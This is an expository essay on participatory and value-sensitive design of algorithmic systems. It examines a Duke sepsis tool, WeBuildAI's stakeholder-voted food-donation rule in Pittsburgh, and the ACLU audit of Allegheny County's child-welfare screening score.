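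A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised a conflict over autonomy. Emergency doctors insisted on making the final diagnosis and ordering tests and drugs themselves. The developers left those tasks to the doctors and had the tool assist with work the doctors valued less. The developers also invited the people behind the existing sepsis tool to help design the experiment that would evaluate the new one.

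Kellogg and colleagues conclude that clinicians adopt tools more readily when developers increase the benefits to them, reduce their work and protect their core tasks. But they give no adoption rates, and they concentrated on tools that Duke had introduced successfully. Teams may have taken the same steps on other tools and failed. The negotiations in the study were between groups of staff and did not include patients, although a patient sent home with a blood clot has more to lose than either department.

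### How often health projects use the method

Few published projects in health AI appear to use value sensitive design. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, searched the medical database PubMed for work from 2022 to January 2024. They found 819 records, examined 70 more closely, and included nine. They counted studies that contained elements of the method even if the researchers never named it, so explicit use was even rarer.

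Of the nine, six identified values and only two got as far as prototypes. Most focused on individual or professional values, above all trust, and paid little attention to organisational values such as employees' well-being or social values such as justice. This matches the Duke study's focus on the people who operate a tool, and leaves out much of what people in Boston disagreed about.

Two of the studies dealt directly with conflicts. One involved 17 patients, clinicians and designers of software that predicts death. A hospital would use the software to decide which patients to talk to about their end-of-life wishes. The researchers found five "values collisions", including over who should see the prediction. In response, the design team made clear that the hospital would use the predictions only to find patients who needed that conversation. The other study involved 41 people, including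 people with dementia and their relatives, in designing a tracking app for a Danish municipality, where safety and privacy conflicted.

The 819 were search results, many of them irrelevant, so nine out of 819 isn't the share of health AI projects that use the method. The reviewers searched only one database, and companies may do such work without publishing it. Still, Long and colleagues found the evidence too limited to recommend that health AI researchers adopt the method widely, and called for more studies. Outside health care, van de Poel also knows of few good examples in which a team considered several values throughout the design process and someone systematically evaluated the result.

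### Who decides who counts as a stakeholder

TNO's researchers decided who attended each session, and Duke's developers decided which staff to consult. Value sensitive design gives designers wide discretion, because almost anyone could be an indirect stakeholder and they have to pick the "key" ones.

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that the definition is both too broad and too narrow. They imagine software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If it overestimates the risk, courts may send more people to prison, and the owner of a private prison will earn more. Because the software affects the owner, the owner counts as a stakeholder under the definition, and designers should value the owner's perspective. They also imagine that the people of Earth elect an alien legislator who lives light years away. Voters have given the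 alien authority over the software, but the alien is not a stakeholder under the definition because it neither uses the software nor is affected by it.

The first half of the argument assumes that calling someone a stakeholder means giving weight to what they want. A designer could instead study the prison owner's interests to guard against them. Van de Poel similarly writes that designers should examine whether there are good reasons to pursue stakeholders' values rather than accept them uncritically. He suggests doing this through collective deliberation, which again raises the problem of whom to invite.

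Ajmani and colleagues propose counting only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, unless the prison company buys the software and so gains a contractual claim. An insurer that paid for a lung-disease app would qualify in the same way, and designers could not use the test to decide whether to put the insurer or the patients first. A second proposal draws on critical race theory and gives priority to marginalised groups, so a defendant from a racial minority would come before the prison owner. This ranks the stakeholders and makes the designer's moral position explicit, but it will persuade only those who share that position. The same problem arises in a real case, that of the families in Allegheny County's child-welfare system, which is discussed later.

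### No rule for settling conflicts

Even the right participants may disagree. Friedman and colleagues ask how to trade autonomy against security, and whether moral values should outweigh matters of taste, but they leave these questions open. In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the method lacks a normative basis. Without one, a team has no principled reason to favour one value over another. Other critics say the method assumes too many universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers work among people who disagree about values, and are often unsure what is right, so it would be a mistake to commit the method to a single moral theory.

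He offers several techniques instead. A team can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. It can look for another legitimate interpretation of a value that removes the conflict, or invent a design that avoids it, much as Duke did when it created a position to screen kidney alerts. It can include features that nearly everyone wants and leave out those that some strongly oppose. Stakeholders may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A patient might want the lung app to offer a nurse's phone line for reassurance, while an insurer might want the same line to reduce visits to the doctor.

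A team can make progress without a complete moral theory, as Van de Poel argues, but these techniques work only when an acceptable design exists. If the insurer's limit on cost and the patients' minimum for safety rule out every option, someone has to relax their requirement, and the techniques do not determine who. Van de Poel also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else.

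### Values that emerge in use

Some values become apparent only after people start using a system. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep diaries of moments when the model's behaviour did not fit the situation, and then to discuss in workshops what had been at stake. One had asked for help planning how to respond if people in a mental health study became distressed, and the model suggested that the study was flawed because it excluded people in the middle of a crisis. Another had asked about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Participants rarely stated their values outright, and these emerged instead from such frustrations.

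The study suggests that a workshop held before launch will miss some of what people care about, however well the team runs it. It does not show that values change once a system is in use, because the researchers did not measure anyone's values before and after. The 12 participants may have cared about the same things all along and noticed them only when the model got them wrong. None of them was using a clinical tool.

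Values themselves can also change. Van de Poel points out that new values emerge in society, old ones gain or lose importance, and people come to understand a value differently. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel watched even when it wasn't recording, which drew attention to a kind of privacy that had little to do with stored data. Even when a value stays the same, a tool's effect on it can change. Ziegfeld and colleagues suggest that advice to manage COPD at home might at first increase a patient's sense of autonomy and later leave the patient feeling unsupported.

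Defenders can answer that these design methods already call for monitoring after launch. Arzberger and colleagues would go further and let users adjust a system's behaviour as they use it, for example with sliders that trade one value against another. They acknowledge that this could burden users, and several participants said they would not always want to step in when the model got something wrong. A patient struggling for breath would find it even harder to adjust an app's settings, so much of the work would fall to the hospital. The hospital would need a way to check whether the app still served the values it was designed for, but Van de Poel writes that no good method for this exists.

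## Food donations in Pittsburgh, where stakeholders built and voted on the rule

In Boston and at Duke, professionals decided how to combine what different stakeholders wanted. At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, stakeholders did more of this work themselves. Each built a small computer model of their own judgement, and the models voted on which organisation should receive each food donation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the project. An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), applied the same idea to dilemmas for self-driving cars.

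### The decision and the people involved

Shops and other donors call the charity when they have surplus food that will soon expire. A dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and posts the delivery on an app, where volunteer drivers can claim it. On a busy day one dispatcher had to place over 100 donations and often chose whichever organisation was convenient. As a result, a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

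The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread donations more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance equity against efficiency. The researchers defined equity as giving to recipients in greater need and measured efficiency by distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but can leave out poor neighbourhoods.

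Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white. The researchers did not invite the people who eat the food, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

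### Building a model of each participant

The researchers took the factors for the models from interviews in an earlier study of the charity, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They kept the eight that people had mentioned most often and had reliable data: travel time; the organisation's size; the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in the area it serves; the time since it last received a donation; the donations it received over the past three months; and whether the food was a common type such as bread. They left out the organisation's type and address, which might have indicated its clients' race, age or gender and biased the answers.

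Participants then built their models in three sessions:

1. *Paired choices.* A program showed two imaginary recipients, described by the eight factors, and the participant chose which should get the donation. After 40 to 50 such choices, the program estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor.
2. *Hand-written rules.* The participant assigned points to each factor, for example more points for a higher poverty rate, tried the rule on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 paired questions to retrain their first model.
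3. *Inspection.* A researcher showed the participant graphs of both models, without revealing which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers. The participant chose the model that better represented their views.

The learned model scores each recipient by a weighted sum of the eight factors, much as the value systems defined earlier score options.

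Only 15 people finished all the sessions. Ten of them chose the learned model, and five chose the rule they had written themselves. For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of answers on 50 new pairs, and the hand-written rules predicted 78 per cent. For one volunteer, the learned model predicted only 56 per cent, little better than chance, while the hand-written rule predicted 80 per cent.

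Some participants chose between their models for reasons other than accuracy. A manager of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case decisions. An employee of the charity had written a rule that favoured poor areas, but her paired choices, which reminded her of daily operations, favoured short journeys. She called the rule idealistic and chose the learned model. Both models reflected something she believed, so the elicitation method partly determined which of her values would count.

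### Combining the rankings by Borda count

For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients. Borda count then converts each ranking into points. With *m* recipients, the one ranked first gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The recipient with the most points across all the rankings wins.

Suppose a donation could go to a distant pantry in a poor area, a nearby after-school club or a shelter. A volunteer ranks the pantry first, then the shelter, then the club. Someone from a recipient organisation ranks them pantry, club, shelter, and an employee of the charity ranks them club, shelter, pantry.

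| Recipient | Volunteer | Recipient organisation | Employee | Total with equal votes | Total if the employee's vote counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Club | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shelter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The pantry wins if all votes count equally, and the club wins if the employee's vote counts twice. If the shelter then closes for the day, the pantry and the club tie at two points each, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This can happen because Borda count does not satisfy one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

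The researchers chose Borda count as the voting rule because it is simple and works well despite errors in the models. They explained it to five participants at a workshop and to others in interviews. The participants accepted the rule without really choosing it. They liked that it gave every organisation a score, and some called it democratic, but three said they found it hard to think of an alternative.

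The program showed the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and each group's average ranking of them. Often none of the twelve was any group's first choice, because Borda count favours recipients that most voters rank fairly high, even if no voter ranks them first. Seven participants asked to see each group's first choice as well.

### Who set the weight of each vote

All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Asked to divide up the voting power, they gave the charity's staff an average of 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Of 15 people, 13 gave staff the most, because staff run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or tied for last.

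Members of each group shared its votes equally. Out of 100 votes, each employee had about 15, each person from a recipient organisation had 3, and each donor had fewer than 2. Three employees together held almost half the votes, although the algorithm was meant to correct the habits of the charity's dispatchers.

These weights are easier to defend than weights set by a developer because the charity did not impose them. But the participants' reason for them is only partly convincing. Staff know best which deliveries are practical, but that doesn't make them experts on how many extra miles a poorer neighbourhood deserves. The average also depended on whom the researchers invited and who was still taking part when they asked. Only two donors finished all the sessions, and the people who eat the food had no say in the weights or the vote.

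Later work has tried to set weights more democratically. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development and that the public should decide these weights too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, residents vote online on the main settings of the allocation rule before it runs. Under both proposals, someone still has to decide who sits on the council or votes on the settings, so the dispute moves to an earlier stage. Bachmann and colleagues also want stakeholders to decide first whether to build a system at all, whereas in Pittsburgh the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm.

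### What the groups wanted and how the rule performed

The groups agreed on a lot. Each group's average model had distance among its top three factors and favoured recipients in greater need. They disagreed mainly over how to balance the factors. Staff gave travel time and the time since the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally. Participants also disagreed about whether to prioritise larger or smaller organisations, but few thought size mattered much.

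Staff had assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives. Some did, but others gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee said the charity probably heard mainly from the volunteers who minded long drives.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one receives them all.

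| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule did better than the dispatchers on both equity and efficiency, so the two conflicted less than the charity had feared. The dispatchers fell short on both because, under time pressure, they relied on organisations they remembered.

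The comparison has two weaknesses. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food, but it could not test whether the rest would have answered the phone or whether a volunteer would have claimed the trip, both of which real dispatchers had to deal with. The researchers also compared the rule only with the dispatchers and with random choice. Random choice spread donations still more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so an even spread alone does not show that the voting helped. The rule did steer food towards poorer areas, but a simple formula written by one employee might have done so too.

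### How taking part changed people's views

In interviews, all participants said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups had increased their trust in the algorithm and the organisation. Eight had become more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help said he now trusted it "wholeheartedly". Employees discovered that they had each been applying different criteria.

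But openness reduced one volunteer's trust in the charity. She saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most, and concluded that their principles differed from hers. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it. She accepted the procedure while rejecting the values of its most powerful voters, which is the kind of agreement LaCroix's critics hope for. But like almost all the participants, she was glad that a human dispatcher would make the final decision.

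These interviews are weak evidence of how a wider public would react, because the participants had volunteered and their interviewers had built the system. A manager from a donor organisation said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, which most people affected by an algorithm will never be able to do.

### What the charity put into use

There appears to be no public record that dispatchers ever used the voted rule for live donations. Lee and colleagues built an interface into the charity's software and had participants try it on a researcher's laptop, but left field use as the next step.

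In 2024 Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, released a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on *WeBuildAI*. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have not had a donation for a while. The description mentions no individual models, votes or group weights.

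Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the charity's staff had weighted most heavily. The tool leaves out local food insecurity, which mattered more to other participants. Food Rescue Hero's reason is that the data are patchy and using them would help only some of its partner charities. The tool in use is closer to the staff's priorities than to the volunteer's.

In *People Over Algorithms*, an article for the platform, Ridge reports that deliveries have since doubled at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. This is encouraging, but some of these sites would probably have received more anyway, since a site with unusually few deliveries in one period tends to have more in the next. Dispatchers still make the final choice.

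### How stable are paired choices?

The method assumes that a person's choices between two options reflect a lasting view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 404 people who chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person judged 60 pairs per session in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the same pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models trained on different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. An earlier, smaller study with ten sessions, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found that answers were less stable on pairs people considered difficult.

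Some changes in people's judgments are improvements. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people who were asked for their reasons changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. In Pittsburgh, a volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count. Other changes come from tiredness or inattention, and Keswani and colleagues point out that the two kinds cannot be distinguished from paired choices alone. The Pittsburgh method handles this better than most because participants wrote down a rule, answered again and inspected the result. But they approved their models only once, and a model that votes for years may come to represent views its participant no longer holds.

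Random errors should partly cancel out when many models vote. They cancel less when three people hold 46 per cent of the power.

### The labour involved, and larger groups

The four individual sessions took over four hours per person, not counting the extra questions, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. The resulting rule had only eight factors, and Lee and colleagues say that algorithms with hundreds would need new techniques.

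Paired choices can work on a larger scale. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) spent two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal collecting 37,710 comparisons of street images, and used them to train an image generator. When residents compared its images with the original model's, they preferred the trained model 700 times, the original 300 times, and neither 1,100 times. Mushkani argues that designers should use such neutral answers to prompt discussion and not force them into a ranking. A program that asks people to pick one of two recipients would not record that uncertainty.

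Developers can also save labour by replacing some of the people. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) give each stakeholder a separate reward function, which scores every action and outcome from 0 to 1, and then test several rules for reaching a compromise. Stakeholders can supply these scores, or developers can generate them. A charity that used generated scores would get a rule that looks much like Pittsburgh's, but without the discussions that led participants to trust the rule and staff to question their assumptions. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, a workshop proposal that Lee co-wrote, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) warn of such "pseudo-participation" and find limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

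Borda count is already used implicitly on a much larger scale than in Pittsburgh. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when developers train one model on many people's choices between pairs of options, as they do for chatbots, the model ranks options as Borda count would. The people who make those choices have usually not agreed to any voting rule. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests an explicit version, in which stakeholders contribute separate models to a larger system and a Borda vote combines their rankings, but does not implement it.

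### A shared mission

Pittsburgh's greatest advantage may have been that everyone involved wanted surplus food to reach people who needed it. The stakes of any one decision were also low. Volunteers could decline a trip, and an organisation that missed one donation might get the next. In Boston, by contrast, each family faced a single school start time that would shape its mornings all year.

With more at stake, participants would have more reason to manipulate the vote. Lee and colleagues consider manipulation virtually impossible, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and no one can foresee the effect of a given answer. The effect on any single donation is indeed unforeseeable, but a pantry in a poor area would still gain over time from exaggerating how much poverty matters. The researchers accept that resistance to manipulation needs testing in real use. They also do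 not know how the method would work among people with polarised opinions. They write that voting might then be the only way to reach a decision, or that the parties might first need to debate in public.

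## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County and the values in its score

Since August 2016, the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of suspected child neglect. The scores help staff decide which families to investigate. An investigation can rescue a child from serious harm, but it can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and some investigations end with a child in foster care. Stakeholders broadly agree that children should be safe, but they disagree about what the score measures, whose records it should use, and whether the county should have the tool at all.

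### How the tool scores a family

When someone reports a concern, a call screener gathers details about the household and recommends either investigating the report ("screening it in") or dismissing it. State law requires an investigation of any alleged abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers only less severe reports. The county received 11,751 of these in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

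The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. Its developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, built it from nearly 77,000 past reports. The first version drew on 21 sources, including child-welfare files, county jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The second version, launched in late 2018, added birth records and left out public-benefits data and most mental health records. Neither version used race, although the county accepts that other factors, such as criminal history, correlate with race.

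The program converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the children in the developers' test data, so a 20 means the child's estimated risk is in the top 5 per cent. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If it is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to dismiss the report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in a review of research on the tool that supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do, and that investigators never see the score. The department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use.

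### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, published *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick and colleagues' audit of the screening tool's second version. The audit treats the developers' technical choices as policy decisions made without political debate.

One such choice was which outcome to predict. The county wants to find children who face serious abuse or neglect, but its records show only what callers reported and what officials did. The tool therefore predicts removal from home as a proxy, like the arrests in LaCroix's example of predictive policing. The county defends this proxy by arguing that a judge decides on removal and that lawyers represent the parents, the children and the county. The auditors reply that removal is still an action by the authorities. The tool also influences removals, because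 a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can lead to a removal. If officials remove a child unnecessarily, the high score still counts as a correct prediction.

The county's best evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits comes from hospital records. Under the first version, 0.65 per cent of children with a score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-harm or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with a score of 1. Scores from the second version also correlated with injuries from abuse. These checks cannot show how many of the removals the score predicts are necessary.

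The proxy benefits the agency because it makes the agency's own past actions the standard of accuracy. It also benefits children in the kinds of danger that courts recognise, but it disadvantages parents in any group from which officials have removed children too readily. The department's web page now says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm", so a reader could easily miss that it predicts an official decision.

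The first version of the screening score also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this proxy because new reports were only weakly related to serious abuse, and because reporting is the most racially unequal step in the process.

### Whose records the tool uses

One of the county's goals was to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". This favoured officials who wanted the fullest picture of a household. It also favoured wealthier families, because the county's database has a record when a parent uses a public clinic but not when a parent pays for private therapy.

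The auditors compared people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history in the county's mental health and addiction services. Those linked to such a history scored up to three points higher. The US Department of Justice was also concerned that the tool might flag parents with disabilities, according to HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that worked with the ACLU on the analysis.

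If anyone in the household has been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, the model counts that against the family, whatever the charge and however long ago it was. Twenty-seven per cent of the reports about Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 per cent of those about other households.

The auditors retrained the model without these records to see how much they contributed to its accuracy. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a judge later removed from home scores higher than one who stayed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Without the juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out all the "ever" records had the same small effect.

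This weakens the argument that the tool needs such records to protect children. But leaving them out would have narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among reports involving five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever" records, the gap was 15.6 points. The stronger reason to remove these records is that families cannot change them.

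### One label for a whole household

The developers also had to decide how to present the scores when a household has several children. The auditors imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. Only the highest score counts, so the whole household falls under the high-risk protocol because of the 15-year-old's score, even though the caller was worried about the five-year-old.

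Taking the highest score makes larger families look riskier. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent of individual children. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.85³) of containing at least one such score. Siblings share many records, so the true figure is lower, but an extra child can raise the household's score and cannot lower it. In the auditors' data, the protocol would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk and 20 per cent of others. Family size does not fully explain the difference, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

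The rule favours the child in greatest danger and the officials who would be held responsible for missing that child, but it subjects large families to more investigations. The designers of the lung-disease app made the same kind of choice when they had it always give the most cautious advice. The county can fairly reply that its staff had to assess every child in a household before the tool existed, and that a teenager at serious risk deserves attention whichever child the caller named. However, the county could have shown screeners all the scores and let them judge.

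The label "high risk" also hides how uncertain the prediction is. Fewer than half of the children with the highest possible score are later removed from home. The preselected decision favours managers, who wanted staff to follow the score more consistently, over screeners who preferred to rely on their own judgement.

### What families and call screeners said

Affected families have objected to the treatment of poverty as a pathology, as well as to details of the score. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites this objection from a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote that study.

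For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. The responses were mostly negative, according to the 2024 review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Participants felt that such tools perpetuate racism and extend surveillance by an agency that punishes families instead of supporting them. They wanted families to have more say, and thought the county should have given families the money it spent on the tool. The department noted that nobody had shown the participants evidence about the tool's effect on racial gaps, and that some of their complaints concerned the child-welfare system as a whole.

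Call screeners had different complaints. In early 2017, 18 of them answered a survey for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). Half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. One said that the score "frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". Nearly all said they understood what the score predicted, but later interviews showed that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly altered details to find out, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as a collaborative "game".

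The screeners did not follow the tool blindly. During its first year, a fault produced some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners' decisions matched the scores the tool should have shown more closely than the incorrect scores it did show.

The parties also seem to mean different things by fairness. Some people in the discussion groups wanted the tool to ignore demographic factors and postcodes. Some screeners instead considered a family's circumstances, and disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected poverty. The county checked whether the model was about as accurate for Black children as for others, and whether staff investigated them at similar rates. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a method for eliciting such views,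 meant to complement participatory design, public engagement and evaluations of a tool's effects. Eliciting these views does not reconcile them, and some measures of fairness are incompatible, as Amsterdam found with its welfare check.

### Two comparisons of the racial gap

Critics and defenders of the tool cite figures on race that seem to contradict each other. Pandey and Saxena report a finding by Cheng and colleagues in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If staff had followed every recommendation the tool made, there would have been a 20 per cent disparity between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. These must be percentage points, because the ACLU's audit describes the same change as a reduction of 11 per cent, which is 20 minus 9. As a proportion, the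 gap fell by 55 per cent.

Defenders compare the present system with the one it replaced. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) examines how the gap changed after the launch, using reports that the tool did not affect to account for other changes over the same period. A 2023 version, summarised in the county's review, found that the gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool. However, a separate evaluation in Allegheny estimated that the gap in investigations across all reports fell by about a third, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found that the gap halved.

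Both sets of findings can be true. Screeners using the tool appear to treat Black and white families more equally than the tool alone would, and more equally than screeners did without it. Pandey and Saxena credit the improvement to the workers' discretion. But screeners also had discretion before 2016, when the racial gap was apparently wider, so discretion alone is unlikely to explain the change.

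In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services noted that staff investigated only about 61 per cent of the reports that the tool marked for investigation, and it considered stronger measures to make them follow the tool. Managers worried about the children in the other 39 per cent, who did face a higher risk of serious injury. But if overrides keep the racial gap down, closer agreement with the tool could widen it.

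The gap can also narrow without a drop in investigations. In the county's first evaluation, the disparity in opened cases fell largely because the agency opened more cases on white children. An official may see this as fairer and better protection for those children, while a parent who considers the agency punitive may see only that it now reaches more families.

### The county's case

Allegheny County was more open about its tool than many public bodies would have been. It invited bids and received 15, and it commissioned an ethical review before the launch. It spent about a third of the first version's $1.2 million cost on two outside evaluations and published both.

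The ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, argued that the county should compare the tool with the decisions staff would otherwise make, since those decisions also contain errors and bias. Their analysis, in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), found "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Before the county adopted the tool, staff dismissed reports on one in four of the children whom the model rated as highest-risk. They investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 per cent of those investigations led to a child's removal from home within two years.

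The comparison with unaided judgement is the county's strongest argument, and critics who describe only the tool's flaws do not answer it. But the argument depends on what an investigation does to a family. Dare and Gambrill argued that the tool differs from predictive policing because a high score leads to further inquiry and help, not punishment. The people in the discussion groups disputed this. Under the first version, about 9 per cent of the investigations that followed these reports led to a child's removal within 90 days, a risk that may outweigh any offer of help in a parent's mind.

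Dare and Gambrill also raised the problem of consent, since people may have no real choice about giving their data to public services. They thought the tool's use was legitimate if staff were already entitled to see the data. The county replied that consent and privacy were not relevant, because screeners could already look up the same records. But people who accept screeners finding scattered records by hand may not accept a tool that combines those records into a score for every family.

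Researchers at Stanford University who evaluated the tool found that screeners identified more children who needed help, without a rise in the overall rate of investigations. The tool was also meant to make individual screeners more consistent. The researchers found no evidence that it did, but they had too few screeners to detect anything but a large change.

### Did the county absorb participation without changing?

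In an October 2026 paper, Pandey and Saxena argue that public bodies record participation in a way that protects them from it. They call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it decides in advance what its forms and reports will cover. These have room for attendance figures and suggestions for improvement, but not for a demand to scrap the system or a claim that it treats poverty as guilt. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people, even though their most serious objections had no effect.

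Pandey and Saxena base their argument on a close reading of 22 documents, eight of them from Allegheny, about three American cases. They note that the county's account of its engagement gives the number of meetings but not what anyone said. The process evaluation names officials, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants, but no affected families. Pandey and Saxena write that the discussion recorded there was about data ownership.

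The county's record is fuller than they suggest. The passage they quote goes on to describe three open meetings, to which the county invited over 30 groups, including the ACLU. Hornby Zeller Associates also list "consumer groups", which can include people who use the county's services, among the audience for its presentations. The same evaluation reports that stakeholders asked whether the tool would maintain or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities. Still, it quotes no affected parent, and the county responded to the question about race mainly by leaving race out of the model, which did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

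Pandey and Saxena also claim that the most challenging objections are absent from every official record, but the county's 2024 review lists complaints about surveillance and racism, and the view that the money should have gone to families. The county still rejected these objections in the review, writing that the concerns "did not appear justified". Its plans include better training and clearer scores for screeners, but no role for families. Evidence about racial gaps may answer a claim that the tool increases bias, but it can't show that a predictive model is a better use of money than direct help for poor families.

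Some participants did change the tool. Call screeners asked for the second version to take account of the current allegation. The county had left this out because it wanted the model to assess long-term risk and the screener to assess the allegation. It gave in because the change increased the screeners' confidence in the score. The county needed the screeners to use the tool, but it could score families without their consent. This difference in bargaining power explains the outcome at least as well as the categories in the county's documents.

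The evidence for the trap in Allegheny has other weaknesses. Pandey and Saxena planned to include a document written by the community in each case, but all eight documents they list for Allegheny are official. Their account of the families' objections relies on academic studies published years after the launch. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not measure how often they had agreed.

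Their other two cases suggest what might give affected people more power. In Detroit, residents spoke against police facial recognition at public hearings, but the city council renewed the contract. In Oakland, an ordinance lets the council approve surveillance technology only after it has considered a privacy commission's advice and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. But a 2021 lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents from the commission, which had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff.

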